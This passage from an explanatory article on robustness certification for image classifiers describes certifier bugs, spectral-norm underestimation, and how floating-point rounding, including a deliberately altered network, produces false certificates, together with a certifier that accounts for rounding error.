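Another bug made the program certify, at any budget, any output whose logits were all equal. An attacker could search for an image that sets every logit to zero and receive a certificate for it.

Even correct code can underestimate the spectral norm. Many programs use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much the vector stretches. For a matrix that triples the first feature and leaves the second unchanged, starting from (1, 1), the estimates are 2.24, 2.86 and 2.98, approaching the true value of 3 from below. A certificate divides by this estimate, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and formally verified their certifier's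 code.

The layers can also break the bound. Lai and colleagues found that LOT, an earlier design that approximates its orthogonal matrices iteratively, could fail to produce an orthogonal matrix even after 50 iterations. LipNeXt also uses approximations, and trains in a 16-bit number format to save time. Brau and colleagues point out that its bound therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. Computing an upper bound on the norms of the finished weights would show how far, if at all, the constant exceeds 1.

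### Rounding in the deployed network

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round the result of every operation. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) warned that rounding can make a certified radius too large, leaving adversarial examples inside it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether this still happens when the certifier computes exactly and only the network rounds. Lipschitz certificates are conservative, and that margin might have been enough to absorb the rounding errors.

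Floating-point arithmetic produced some false certificates, but the effect was negligible for normally trained networks. In 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at perturbation budgets between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic, the budgets rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, which is closer to the range that matters. At the standard budgets, a PGD search over ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexample to any certified test image on the three 32-bit networks, though it could have missed some.

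An attacker who supplies the network can make the problem much worse. Murray added a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted its effect from the logits. In exact arithmetic the two cancel almost completely, and the Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on added constants. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail that separates the classes. The altered network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of those images. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on a clothing-image data set and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images.

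A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's certifier instead calculates the largest possible rounding error for any input within the budget and requires the margin to exceed that error as well. It rejected every false certificate from these experiments and took only milliseconds per image. The stricter test reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. So far the certifier covers only networks of fully connected layers, which are much simpler than BRONet or LipNeXt.
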